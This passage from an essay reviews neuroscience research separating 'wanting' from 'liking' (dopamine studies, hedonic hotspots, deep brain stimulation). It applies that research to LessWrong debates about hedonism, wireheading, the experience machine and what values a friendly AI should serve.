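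None of these studies would satisfy a modern reviewer. The patients were seriously ill and depended on the doctors who were questioning them. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* also points out that Heath's "septal region" covered several structures, including part of the ventral striatum, which other researchers study as a reward area in its own right. The same paper says that electrical stimulation there caused some sexual arousal in 54 of Heath's patients but never an orgasm. The half-hour orgasms in Hooper and Teresi's account followed injections of acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, into the brain through a tube.

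Hooper and Teresi asked Heath whether people were as compulsive as Olds's rats. "People don't self-stimulate constantly -- as long as they're feeling good," he replied, adding that the current produces a big response only in people who are depressed. B-19 fits this description. If Heath was right, the electrode relieved misery more than it lifted an already good mood, which counts against using it to produce bliss. Heath gave no figures. One LessWrong commenter remembered a study in which only one participant pressed more than ten times a day, but the passage offered in support contains only Heath's general remark.

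### How researchers measure liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, another chemical messenger, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, thought so too. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) he recalled that experiments on rats forced him and his colleagues to change their minds.

To test the idea, researchers needed a sign of pleasure that did not depend on the animal doing anything to get the food, so they used facial reactions to taste. Human babies, apes, monkeys and rats all lick their lips at something sweet and gape at something bitter. An experimenter can put a solution into a rat's mouth and count the licks and gapes, even if the rat would not have moved to get it. Researchers measure wanting by how fast an animal runs towards food, how hard it works for it and how much it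 eats.

These facial reactions change much as human pleasure does. Hungry rats react more positively to sweetness than full ones. Rats usually gape at water saltier than the sea, and people find it unpleasant. But when they are short of salt, rats lick their lips at it and people say it tastes good. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* used these parallels to argue that liking can be measured objectively.

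However, these facial expressions may occur without any feeling. Babies born without most of the brain's upper part make them, and so do rats that have had much of the brain removed. *The Neuroscience of Pleasure* counts these as cases of pleasure, but they could equally be reflexes. Berridge and his Michigan colleague Terry Robinson put "liking" in quotation marks when they mean the reaction and omit the marks when they mean conscious pleasure. A rat's face is therefore indirect evidence of what it feels, and needs support from experiments in which people say how they feel.

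### Removing and adding dopamine

In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson used a poison to destroy dopamine-producing nerve cells in rats. The rats lost up to 99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and neostriatum, two areas involved in reward. They could still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignored food in front of them and would have starved if nobody had fed them. Yet they reacted normally when the researchers put sugar or bitter quinine in their mouths.

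A damaged rat might lick its lips at sugar out of habit, so Berridge and Robinson also tried to change what the rats liked. After being trained to dislike a sweet taste, the rats reacted to it with disgust. Diazepam, a sedative that makes food more palatable to rats, increased their liking reactions. Rats without "wanting" would starve beside a full dish, so Alexander's post greatly understated the effect when it described them as not especially motivated to seek food.

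Peciña and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, studied mice that had only 10% of the normal amount of the protein that clears dopamine after its release, and therefore 70% more dopamine between nerve cells. The mice ate and drank more than ordinary mice. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they left the start box sooner, paused less often, resisted distractions better and took a straighter path. But sugar in their mouths produced no more liking reactions than it did in ordinary mice.

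Muehlhauser reported these results accurately but left out that the mutant mice learned the runway in fewer trials, which could also explain their eagerness. The mutant mice enjoyed sugar as much as ordinary mice did, so the experiment shows that wanting can increase without an increase in liking. It doesn't show that an animal can want something it doesn't like at all.

In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein published an experiment that came closer to wireheading. They sent current into the hypothalamus of rats, at the sort of site that rats will press a lever for hours to stimulate. The current made the rats eat more, but their faces showed no increase in liking for the food.

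Results in humans mostly match those in animals. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews experiments in which researchers lowered people's dopamine activity and then asked them about drugs and other rewards. The participants wanted the rewards less but liked them as much as before. People with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells, gave normal pleasure ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them. Muehlhauser also cited studies in which volunteers still felt the euphoria of amphetamine or cocaine after taking dopamine-blocking drugs or following a diet that lowers dopamine.

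In a study by Marian Fischman, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The dose was too weak to produce any feeling or any measurable change in heart rate or blood pressure. The users said both buttons were worthless and that they had sampled them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine they believed was a placebo. Robinson and Berridge interpret these results as wanting without conscious desire or pleasure.

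The bloggers' most surprising example was a 2009 study of rats and salt by Amy Tindell and colleagues. The rats had learned that a signal came before a very salty taste, which they disliked. When the researchers then made them short of salt for the first time and gave the signal alone, cells in the ventral pallidum, a reward area deep in the brain, fired strongly. The rats' brains had begun to treat the signal as attractive although the rats had never enjoyed the taste it predicted. Muehlhauser described the study as recording signs of wanting while the rats ate intense salt during their first shortage, but the important recordings came before they tasted any during the shortage.

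This is good evidence against the idea that animals want only what has given them pleasure in the past. But rats that are short of salt do like salt when they taste it, so their wanting came before the pleasure but was not independent of it. Someone who thinks that all motivation ultimately serves pleasure could say that the rats' brains had correctly anticipated a new pleasure.

### Why pleasure is harder to produce

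If dopamine does not cause pleasure, the best candidates are the brain's own opioids. Injecting an opioid drug into certain small areas of the brain, called hedonic hotspots, makes rats react more positively to sugar. Berridge (2009), in *‘Liking’ and ‘wanting’ food rewards*, puts the hotspots in the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum at about a cubic millimetre each. In much of the tissue around the accumbens hotspot, opioids make rats eat more without making them like the food more.

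The hotspots also depend on one another. In 2007, Kyle Smith and Berridge injected an opioid into the accumbens hotspot of rats, which made them like sugar more and eat more. When the researchers also blocked opioids in the ventral pallidum, the rats still ate more but no longer liked sugar more. So pleasure increases only when several sites are active together, although an increase in appetite can begin at one of them.

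Alexander's post described rats that kept eating just as much after researchers had eliminated their liking. Smith and Berridge's experiment resembles that description, but they removed the extra liking that the drug had caused, not the ordinary enjoyment of food.

The table arranges the main results by wanting and liking.

| | Liking present or increased | Liking absent, or no higher than normal |
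|---|---|---|
| **Strong wanting** | Hungry rats eating sugar; rats with an opioid injected into a hotspot | High-dopamine mice; cocaine users pressing for a dose they cannot feel; rats responding to a salt signal before they have ever liked salt |
| **Little or no wanting** | Dopamine-depleted rats with sugar in their mouths; apathetic Parkinson's patients drinking milkshakes | Ordinary rats given quinine or very salty water |

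Electrodes are an imprecise way to stimulate hotspots. Olds estimated that the excitation from his current spread at least half a millimetre from the tip, a sphere of about half a cubic millimetre. That would fit inside a hotspot, but the current also excites nerve fibres passing through and cannot selectively excite the cells that respond to opioids. A surgeon trying to produce pleasure could easily increase appetite instead.

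### Rival accounts of dopamine

Robinson and Berridge report that most emotion researchers no longer believe dopamine causes pleasure. They are judging their own theory, but *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) agrees with its main finding, that changing dopamine activity can alter wanting without altering liking. The paper treats such cases as exceptions, which often result from drugs or other artificial interference. It says wanting and liking normally go together because people want things that they find rewarding.

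Stimulating the brain with a wire is also artificial interference, so this reservation does little to defend the claim that the old electrodes produced pleasure. It matters more to anyone who uses the experiments to explain everyday desires.

The main rival to the wanting account holds that dopamine is a teaching signal. Muehlhauser described it in *The Neuroscience of Desire* shortly before he wrote about wireheading. Dopamine cells respond to the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, and the brain uses that difference to correct its expectation:

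new expectation = old expectation + a × (reward − old expectation)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. If a is 0.5 and a rat that expects nothing receives a reward worth 10, the difference is 10 and its expectation rises to 5. With each further reward the difference shrinks, to 5, then 2.5, and eventually close to 0, although the sugar may taste as sweet as ever. So on this account, too, dopamine is not the same as pleasure.

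The formula also suggests how a wire in the brain could keep someone pressing a button. Suppose each press sends a current that produces the teaching signal directly, as if the press had turned out 10 points better than expected. If a is 0.5, the expected value of pressing rises by 5 each time and never levels off. The person would find the button more and more attractive, however little they enjoyed pressing it.

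The learning account is hard to reconcile with an experiment on mice that cannot make dopamine. *Dopamine in the Brain* describes how researchers gave the mice caffeine, which made them active enough to explore a maze. The mice learned where the food was, as they showed the next time, when a drug restored their dopamine. Dopamine was necessary for seeking the food but not for liking it or learning where it was.

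Another group of researchers links dopamine to effort. *Putting desire on a budget* (2012) reviews work by John Salamone in which changing dopamine activity did not alter which food animals preferred when no food took work to get. When the better food did take work, more dopamine made the animals work harder for it. On this view, dopamine governs how much energy an animal is willing to use to get a reward, and does not necessarily make the reward more attractive.

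The 2018 paper *Locomotor- and Reward-Enhancing Effects of Cocaine Are Differentially Regulated by Chemogenetic Stimulation* fits this view well. It reports an experiment in which a drug quietened dopamine cells in mice. The mice drank as much as before and still preferred sweetened milk to water, but they worked less for the milk at a touchscreen. Drinking usually measures wanting, so a general loss of wanting should have reduced drinking too. But a strong enough loss of dopamine does stop rats eating, and this weaker treatment may have left the mice with enough wanting to drink when drinking took little effort.

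Some scientists still connect dopamine with pleasure. Robinson and Berridge quote the addiction researcher Nora Volkow and her colleagues, who wrote in 2016 that weaker dopamine signalling dulls the reward circuits' "sensitivity to pleasure". In 2019, Laura Ferreri and colleagues found some support for a link. They played music to 27 people who took a drug that raises dopamine, a drug that blocks it and a placebo on different days. The listeners enjoyed the music more on the drug that raises dopamine and less on the one that blocks it. Perhaps dopamine contributes to pleasures that depend on anticipation, such as the pleasure of music, even if it adds nothing to the pleasure of tasting sugar.

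The dopamine findings may not settle what an electrode does. According to Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a thick cable of fibres that rats will eagerly press a lever to stimulate, mainly excite fibres that do not carry dopamine. Pallikaras and Shizgal concluded that these fibres and dopamine cells influence behaviour by separate routes, whereas researchers had long assumed that the fibres work by activating dopamine cells further on. Their evidence was that a drug that raises dopamine affected rats' efforts differently when the rats were working for electrical current and when they were working for light that switched on dopamine cells directly. If they are right, showing that dopamine produces only wanting would not show that electrodes do.

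### What patients feel today

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons now implant electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease, obsessive-compulsive disorder and, experimentally, severe depression. The patients can describe what changes as a doctor adjusts the current.

Some people who receive brain stimulation describe something close to wanting without pleasure. In 2008 Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues reported on three people with severe depression who had electrodes in or near the nucleus accumbens. Soon after the stimulation began, one of them remarked that he was in Cologne and had never visited the cathedral, and he went the next day. Another wanted to take up bowling again. They did not report a sudden improvement in mood.

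Stimulation in the same part of the brain can also feel very good. In *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), Matthis Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins described a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who reported feeling happier as his doctor raised the voltage, until the happiness was almost too much and he preferred a lower setting. He later asked the doctor to make him a little happier again, and the doctor refused.

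The method has had mixed results as a treatment for depression. Several teams have reported that stimulating the medial forebrain bundle brought quick and lasting relief, and that symptoms returned soon after the current stopped. But Pallikaras and Shizgal note that longer randomised trials have not shown a clear difference between real and sham stimulation. They also point out that depressed people usually find sugar about as pleasant as anyone else does, but are less willing to work for rewards. An electrode might therefore help them by restoring motivation without adding pleasure.

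Drugs that raise dopamine have also done poorly against depression, so more dopamine does not seem to reliably make unhappy people happy. Stimulants can briefly lift mood, but trials have given mixed or negative results, and two large ones led a company to drop its plans for Vyvanse as an add-on treatment.

### Could a wire produce pleasure?

Alexander's suspicion about wireheads is reasonable for the hypothalamic sites where rats pressed a lever until they were exhausted, since stimulating those sites increased eating without increasing liking. It does not fit B-19, Delgado's patients who laughed and asked for more, or the man who wanted to be a little happier.

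At three of the 643 contacts in Delgado's summary, patients enjoyed the current, then felt completely satisfied and wanted no more for a while. That is a very small number, and doctors reported the responses without modern controls. But the responses suggest that stimulation can give enjoyment without leaving a person desperate to continue, one of the possibilities Sotala distinguished.

A device built for pleasure would probably have to act on several hotspots at once and affect only particular kinds of cell. Researchers can already target particular kinds of cell in animals by genetically altering them to respond to light. Nobody has used such a device to give a person intense, lasting pleasure, and nobody knows whether the brain would adapt to the stimulation as it does to opioid drugs.

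These difficulties apply to surgeons, but the debate was about a superintelligent AI. Ordinary pleasures produce the same brain states that a wireheading device would have to produce, so there is no known physical reason why one could not work. Alexander himself allowed for a version of wireheading that acts on liking, with the probe "in a different part of the brain".

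## Does the difference between wanting and liking show that pleasure is not everything?

Alexander and Muehlhauser both drew conclusions about human values from the neuroscience of wanting and liking. In January 2010 Alexander argued that people's choices are an unreliable guide to their happiness. His argument depends only on a difference between wanting and liking, which experiments have shown. In June 2011 Muehlhauser argued that people desire more than pleasure, so an AI built to maximise pleasure would not be a friendly AI. His argument also depends on a link between what people want and what an AI ought to give them, which no experiment on dopamine could establish.

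### Alexander's argument about choice

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, a method known as revealed preference. Suppose a man says he loves his family but works such long hours to afford an iPhone that he seldom sees them. An economist using this method would conclude that he values the phone more. Alexander's case against the method has three steps:

1. People choose what they most want.
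2. Partly separate brain systems produce wanting and liking, so a person can want one thing more and like another thing more.
3. Therefore people's choices do not always show what they would enjoy most.

The man may really enjoy his family more than his phone and still feel a stronger pull towards work. Alexander recognised the pattern in himself. He rarely thought about Pringles, but eating one made him badly want another, even though they tasted no better than before. He also loved every moment he spent writing a novel, but never got past the second chapter because he couldn't make himself sit down to write.

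The conclusion follows, but the first step is too simple, and some of Alexander's examples have other explanations. He mentioned people who say they care about the environment and then pollute. A reader replied that one person's restraint does almost nothing for the environment, and that using less oil lowers its price and encourages others to use more. Someone can therefore care a great deal and still see no point in acting alone. Alexander also criticised a joke by the economist Steven Landsburg, who said that New Yorkers who tell pollsters they would leave the city if they could must be lying, since they are free to go. Readers pointed out that "if they could" probably means "if my job and family allowed it". To show that wanting and liking differ, one needs a measure of liking other than what people say and do in cases like these.

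The economist Colin Camerer had made much the same case four years before Alexander. Camerer (2006), in *Wanting, Liking, and Learning*, traced revealed preference to Vilfredo Pareto, who proposed around 1900 that economists should assume that choices match tastes, so that they could do without psychology. Camerer considered this a convention suited to a time when nobody could measure enjoyment. He gave the example of a small child who drinks poison. Under revealed preference, the child either believed the poison was safe or preferred to die. Camerer wanted economists to be able to say that small children want to put everything in their mouths because they have not yet learned what they like.

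Pareto limited the assumption to choices that people make repeatedly. Someone who buys too much of an unfamiliar food will buy less next time, and after enough purchases will buy the right amount. Camerer observed that this correction is slow for complicated goods and impossible for once-in-a-lifetime choices such as a wedding.

Wireheading would violate Pareto's condition in two ways. A person decides only once whether to have the operation, so they can't learn from earlier attempts. They would choose repeatedly whether to press the button, but if the current mimics dopamine's teaching signal, repetition would widen the gap between wanting and liking that Pareto expected it to close.

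Some economists still prefer to judge welfare by people's choices. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, argued that choices are a better foundation than people's reports of their own well-being, although economists should not defer to every choice. He doubted that people keep a running total of how good their experiences are. They probably add up the different aspects only when they have to choose something or answer a question. If so, an answer to "How happy are you?" depends on the occasion as much as a purchase does. This weakens the case for using surveys instead of choices, but it doesn't make a compulsive choice better evidence of enjoyment.

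Another response is to correct for mistakes in people's choices and serve the preferences that remain. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2015), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, objected that this assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a faulty psychology. Alexander's readers could make a similar mistake by treating liking as the true self and wanting as interference.

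### Should an altruist serve wanting or liking?

Alexander also thought utilitarians faced a problem, because if choice follows wanting, maximising utility may leave everyone unhappy. The commenter Pablo objected, and Alexander conceded that he had confused the two meanings of "utility" in this argument.

Hedonistic utilitarians never proposed to maximise whatever people choose, so the concession removes the problem for them. Preference utilitarians must still decide whether a craving counts as a preference. Alexander replied to Pablo that utilitarianism would become much harder if we could not use preferences to decide what is good, and he suspected the same of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

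He ended by asking whether altruists, governments and friendly AIs should serve wanting or liking. Serving only liking could amount to another form of wireheading, while serving only wanting could leave people surrounded by shiny things they don't enjoy. He did not choose between them. In the comments, Vladimir Nesov suggested judging case by case and being ready to discard parts of either.

One commenter preferred having what they wanted to having what would make them happy. They reported that, in the happiness research they had seen, meditation, long walks and giving to charity make people happy, while commuting, stressful work and raising children make them unhappy. A life designed around these findings would have more peaceful hobbies and fewer grand goals, and the commenter thought people would like such a life but not want it. Another reader was astonished. He had read thousands of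 pages of the same research and followed its advice, taking walks, cherishing his friends and caring little about money or a long career. He said he was much happier but constantly struggled not to want other things.

The first commenter's preference was a considered judgement, unlike the craving for a second Pringle. They had compared two kinds of life, with some evidence about each, and preferred the one they expected to be less happy. An altruist who gave them the peaceful life would be overruling that judgement. The example is not fully conclusive, because happiness research reports averages. Another reader pointed out that a quiet life might suit most people and still make a large minority less happy, and the first commenter may have sensed that they belonged to that minority.

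### Muehlhauser's argument about desire

Muehlhauser usually began by asking people whether they would accept a machine that gave them lifelong pleasure, and most said no. Because people can misjudge their own desires, he then turned to neuroscience. With its unstated premises filled in, the argument of *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* runs as follows:

1. If people desired only pleasure, the strength of their wanting would match the pleasure they got or expected.
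2. Experiments show that it does not always match.
3. Therefore people desire more than pleasure.
4. A friendly AI should give people what they desire.
5. Therefore an AI that maximised pleasure alone would not be friendly.

Muehlhauser did not state the first premise or the fourth. One commenter noticed that he was assuming that satisfying desires is what makes a life go well. The commenter found this sensible enough but thought it still needed a defence, because it was not obvious.

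Psychological hedonism is the view that pleasure, including relief from pain, is the only thing people ultimately desire. Ethical hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005), psychologists, economists and philosophers widely accepted simple versions of both in the nineteenth century but widely rejected them in the twentieth.

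John Stuart Mill is one answer to the commenter who asked who argues from the first view to the second. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argued that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, and that people ultimately desire only happiness. He called desiring a thing and finding it pleasant "two different modes of naming the same psychological fact". The dopamine experiments are direct evidence against that claim, since researchers can change one without changing the other. But few hedonists on LessWrong relied on Mill's argument, so refuting it did not answer them.

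### How much is left of psychological hedonism?

The simplest version of psychological hedonism is the view that people always pursue what they expect to enjoy most. Cocaine users who press a button for a dose too weak to feel are a counterexample. The rats that wanted salt before they had ever liked it are another, unless their brains somehow anticipated the new pleasure.

A later experiment makes that reply harder to defend. In 2020 Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Kent Berridge used light to activate cells in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, whenever a rat approached a metal rod that gave electric shocks. Some rats became attracted to the rod and kept returning to touch it, even though it shocked them each time. It is hard to believe they still expected to enjoy it.

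A commenter under *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* defended a more flexible version, in which wanting something means liking the thought of it. The commenter imagined a drug that lets someone save humanity, but then erases their memory of it, causes two minutes of agony and kills them. On this view, a person might well take the drug, but only because the thought of saving humanity is so pleasant. The philosopher Moritz Schlick had proposed something similar in 1930.

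Another reader answered by imagining an AI that makes paperclips. Its builders give it a pleasant feeling whenever it considers a plan that would produce many paperclips, and it always picks the plan that feels best. The AI still wants paperclips, and pleasure is only part of how it chooses. In the same way, someone who takes the drug because they like the thought of humanity surviving is aiming at humanity's survival, so this version of hedonism grants that people desire things other than pleasure. The philosopher Justin Gosling argued in 1969 that much of hedonism's lasting appeal comes from people switching between readings like these when one of them meets an objection.

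### An urge is not a considered desire

The experiments show that not all motivation tracks pleasure. They are much weaker evidence that people want the things Muehlhauser listed, such as seeing Costa Rica or helping loved ones to succeed. A mouse with extra dopamine that runs faster towards sugar has a stronger urge for the same thing, but this does not show that it values anything beyond pleasure.

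One commenter suggested that people may claim to want travel and companionship when they really want a burst of dopamine. On this view, a proper wireheading machine would stimulate wanting and learning as well as liking. Muehlhauser's post describes single cells in the ventral pallidum that carry signals for all three, which makes the idea easy to picture.

A machine that strengthened wanting would not satisfy people's desires. Someone who wants to visit Costa Rica gets what they want by going there, and the machine would leave them at home wanting it more. The idea is stronger as a criticism of Muehlhauser, because the neuroscience describes signals inside the brain, and finding a second or third signal doesn't show that people care about anything outside the brain. Nesov likewise warned that people who gave up "maximise pleasure" might move on to "maximise neural correlates of wanting".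 Muehlhauser replied that he would argue against that view in a separate post.

Camerer's example of compulsive hand-washing separates several things that the word "want" can cover.

| Kind of evidence | What it shows in a compulsive hand-washer |
|---|---|
| Choice | Washes again and again |
| Urge | Feels intensely that the hands are dirty and must be washed |
| Considered desire | Wishes to stop, and takes medication in order to |
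| Liking | Gets little or no pleasure from washing |

Camerer described such patients as taking medication to override their wanting. An economist could instead say that they have a preference about their preferences, but then their choices no longer show unambiguously what they value. The case shows that urges can conflict with considered desires, but because the drugs he mentioned act mainly on serotonin, it doesn't show that dopamine produces every such urge.

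In 1984, Derek Parfit used an imaginary drug to show why the distinction matters. Each morning the user wakes with a very strong desire for an injection, which is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and there is always enough of the drug to satisfy the desire. If satisfying a desire improved a life in proportion to the desire's strength, addicting people to this drug would greatly improve their lives, but few people think it would. The wanting in Muehlhauser's evidence is mostly this kind of desire, and an AI that tried to satisfy it could do so by creating urges that are easy to satisfy.

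Later writers tried to specify which desires an AI should learn from. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argued that preferences inferred from choices leave out too much, including conflicts within a person. In a test called "Less Is More", children point to one of two trays, holding five treats and two treats, and receive the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the five, which gets them two, even though they understand the rule. An AI that looked only at their choices would conclude that they prefer two treats to five.

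Sotala suggested that human values are concepts that people have come to feel good or bad about through past rewards, and that an AI could map these feelings. He tentatively gave liking more weight than wanting, because wanting without liking seemed to him more like a compulsion than a value. The AI would use these feelings to learn what people value, rather than try to maximise pleasure. If someone feels good about honesty, for example, the AI should infer that honesty matters to them and try to be honest with them. But Sotala also proposed that an AI unsure about some future could estimate how much reward a person would get from living in it. An AI that relied heavily on that estimate might rank wireheading very high, so he suggested checking whether the person, given their present values, would approve of having their brain rewritten.

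In 2019 the philosopher Chris Heathwood proposed that satisfying a desire benefits people only if its object genuinely attracts them, and that a mere tendency to pursue something does not count. This excludes a machine that carries out a plan without caring how it turns out. It may not exclude cravings, since dopamine makes a drug or a snack seem attractive. In their 2024 review of addiction research, Robinson and Berridge instead distinguish the dopamine-driven pull from ordinary desire, in which a person has a goal in mind and believes it is worth having. Someone who sincerely wants to stay off a drug can still feel the pull when they see a syringe. Muehlhauser needed ordinary desires of this kind, and the main evidence for them is what people say and do after thinking about it, as the commenter on happiness research did.

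### What people desire and what is good for them

Even if people have considered desires for things besides pleasure, Muehlhauser's conclusion about AI depends on his fourth premise, that a friendly AI should give people what they desire. Ethical hedonists reject that premise, as did several commenters under *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, some of whom thought the neuroscience supported them. One argued that people can be mistaken in what they want but not in what they like. Another asked why they should keep wanting things that would never make them happy just because their genes had wired them that way. A third wrote, "What we 'want' may be complex, but what we 'like' may be simple", and concluded that programming an AI to maximise pleasure might work after all.

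These commenters were right that the experiments do not count against their view. If people can want a dose they cannot feel, wanting something is weak evidence that it is good for them. But this doesn't establish that liking is the only good. The experiments discredit urges as evidence of what is good, and a person who would give up some happiness to finish a book or raise a child may not be acting on an urge.

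Ethical hedonism does not depend on psychological hedonism, the claim that people desire only their own pleasure, and one common form of ethical hedonism is hard to reconcile with that claim. A hedonistic utilitarian who replied to Alexander wanted to convert the universe into utilitronium. He said that whether he enjoyed working for others was basically trivial, and that a miserable but fully committed utilitarian would do more for those who suffer than a happier, half-hearted one like himself. He firmly believed in ethical hedonism, but if he described himself correctly, his strongest desire was for other people's pleasure, which makes him a counterexample to psychological hedonism.

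Hedonists may still have to define pleasure more carefully because of the neuroscience. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, could find no single feeling common to all his pleasures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He therefore defined them as experiences that seem desirable in themselves to the person having them. If "desirable" meant "producing a strong pull to continue", the definition would wrongly count a wirehead's joyless pressing as pleasure and exclude the sweetness that a rat without dopamine seems to enjoy. Sidgwick meant a judgement about the experience, which is closer to a considered desire. A hedonist who follows him needs to distinguish urges from considered desires, which Muehlhauser's argument did not do.

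## Can people care about the world itself and not only about how it feels?

A person who would give up some happiness to finish writing a book seems to want the book itself, not just the feeling of having written it. *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* defends taking such desires at face value. Greg Stock had argued in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible but that he would not take them voluntarily. Stock answered that real research could not compete because the pills would be so much more fun. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be true and said he would therefore make sure never to take one.

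Stock and Yudkowsky agreed about how the pill would feel. Stock assumed that the better feeling was reason enough to take it, but Yudkowsky thought that the pill left out the discovery.

Yudkowsky thought that full value needs both an objective component, such as a genuine discovery, and a subjective one, such as someone's joy in it. The pill lacks the objective component because it provides only the joy. He also imagined a screensaver making beautiful pictures in a closed room that no one ever enters, and decided that he would not value it because nobody would enjoy the pictures.

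It matters a lot whether joy and real discovery add or multiply. Suppose a working scientist has 3 units of joy and 1 unit of discovery, while someone on the pill has 10 units of joy and no discovery. If the two add, the person on the pill has a total of 10 and the scientist has 4. If they multiply, the scientist has 3 and the person on the pill has 0, however much joy the pill gives. Yudkowsky wrote only that both are needed for "full value", so he may have thought that joy alone is worth something, but he did not say how much.

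He had the same attitude to love. It would disturb him if people retreated into holodecks, the simulation rooms of *Star Trek*, and fell in love with mindless characters, even if they never found out that the characters were mindless. He would not enter one himself even if a pill could make him forget having done so. He also did not want a hidden manipulator to arrange people's lives, however pleasant the result. Nobody in these cases would know the truth, so a hedonist could not explain his objections in the way they might explain people's refusal of the Stock pill, by saying that it would sadden people to know that the joy was fake.

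A LessWrong commenter quoted a harsher example by the blogger Alonzo Fyfe. A kidnapper gives a parent two options. In the first, he tortures the child but sends the parent cheerful fake letters. In the second, the child grows up healthy, with an education and a good job, but the parent hears faked screams and believes the torture is real. After choosing, the parent forgets having made the choice. Fyfe expected the vast majority of parents to pick the second option, even though it makes them miserable.

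Let W be the state of the world and O(W) what the parent perceives of it. People who care only about their own feelings rank the options by O(W), so they pick the first. A parent who picks the second ranks them by W. One reader had thought that "happiness" and "utility" meant the same thing until they read a similar example, about a friend's death and a brain modification that only makes it seem that the friend has died. They then took utility to depend on how the world is, and happiness on how it appears to be.

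Fyfe's example is good evidence that people care about more than their own experiences. It is weaker support for refusing Yudkowsky's pill, because the child has feelings too, and a hedonistic utilitarian would also spare the child. To defend that refusal, Yudkowsky has to hold that a discovery can matter apart from anyone's feelings about it.

### Is it only attachment to a means?

One LessWrong commenter compared Yudkowsky to a woman who is dying of a disease but refuses antibiotics to keep her body natural. The commenter thought that science is a tool for making people happier and that Yudkowsky had turned it into a terminal value "just because he can".

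Other readers replied that the woman is probably confused about what "natural" means. They argued that if she knew more chemistry and medicine, she would see that her body is already unnatural in many ways, and she might take the drug. Yudkowsky was not making a similar mistake, since he already accepted that the pill would feel better. One reader added that even a hedonist should want science to continue, because once everyone is orgasmium, nobody is left to find out whether greater pleasure was possible. That is a fair practical point, but it defends science only as a means to pleasure.

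A commenter under muflax's post admitted that some of these values may have begun as means. Knowledge, money and strength help people get other things, and evolution made people enjoy acquiring them. A thorough wireheading procedure would therefore make someone delight in knowledge and strength that they did not have. The commenter did not object to fake good food, because "the semblance of pleasure is pleasure", but did not think this was true of power.

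How a desire began doesn't settle what it aims at now. Mill, a hedonist, observed that people first want money for what it buys and often end up wanting it for itself. We can fairly call a miser foolish for starving beside his gold, since he has lost what made it worth having. But calling Yudkowsky foolish in the same way assumes that pleasure is what makes discovery worth having, which is the point in dispute.

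An early commenter under *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* objected that Yudkowsky had stopped asking why. The commenter argued that since other people do not value discovery, Yudkowsky must value it because doing so makes him happy, but conceded that this makes happiness the final reason "by definition, not by evidence". One can ask why anyone values happiness, and a hedonist has to stop asking why at that point too.

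### The experience machine

Nozick's machine does everything the Stock pill does and also keeps users from noticing what is missing. In his 1974 version, "superduper neuropsychologists" stimulate the brain of a person floating in a tank so that the person feels they are writing a great novel or making a friend. The user comes out every two years to choose more experiences. In his 1989 version, users choose once, for the rest of their lives, and forget having plugged in. Friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines for everyone, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

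The machine is a better test than a wire of whether people care about reality. Someone might refuse a wire because it offers only one monotonous feeling, but the machine can supply variety, difficulty and even uncertainty.

Nozick expected most people to refuse the experience machine, and many philosophers thought this refuted hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* distinguishes a bad version of the argument from a better one. The bad version infers that reality is valuable from the fact that most people value it. But most people also value wealth, and it does not follow that everyone should. In the better version, the best explanation of why reality matters to so many people is that it really is valuable. This version fails if something else explains their refusals better.

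In February 2010 the LessWrong member Psychohistorian answered denisbider and Sotala by retelling the story from the seller's side. *A Much Better Life?* is an internal memo from Gamma, the head of hedonic maximisation at the Omega Corporation. Gamma's department sells a simulator that gives each customer the most enjoyable life they could have and erases the memory of entering it. Sales are poor, and Gamma cannot understand why. People refuse even a free trial, several because the researchers promised they would never want to come back. Gamma proposes to install customers by force and bill them for it, but worries that "there's something we're just not getting".

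The joke depends on readers seeing what Gamma misses. The customers believe everything Gamma tells them about how the simulator feels, but still say no because they want to accomplish things. The memo contains no argument to persuade a reader who shares Gamma's puzzlement, and muflax wrote the next year that he genuinely felt like Gamma.

### What people choose in surveys

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, published a test of the intuition in 2010. He asked undergraduates who had not studied philosophy whether they would leave a simulation if they learned that they had spent their whole life in it. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% wanted to return to reality when he told them nothing about their real lives. That share was 13% when he told them to imagine that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when they were to imagine that they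 were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

De Brigard concluded that people want to keep the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call this kind of irrational preference status quo bias. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers (2013) cited experiments in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could swap it for the other for free. Only about 10% swapped, although roughly half should have preferred the other gift.

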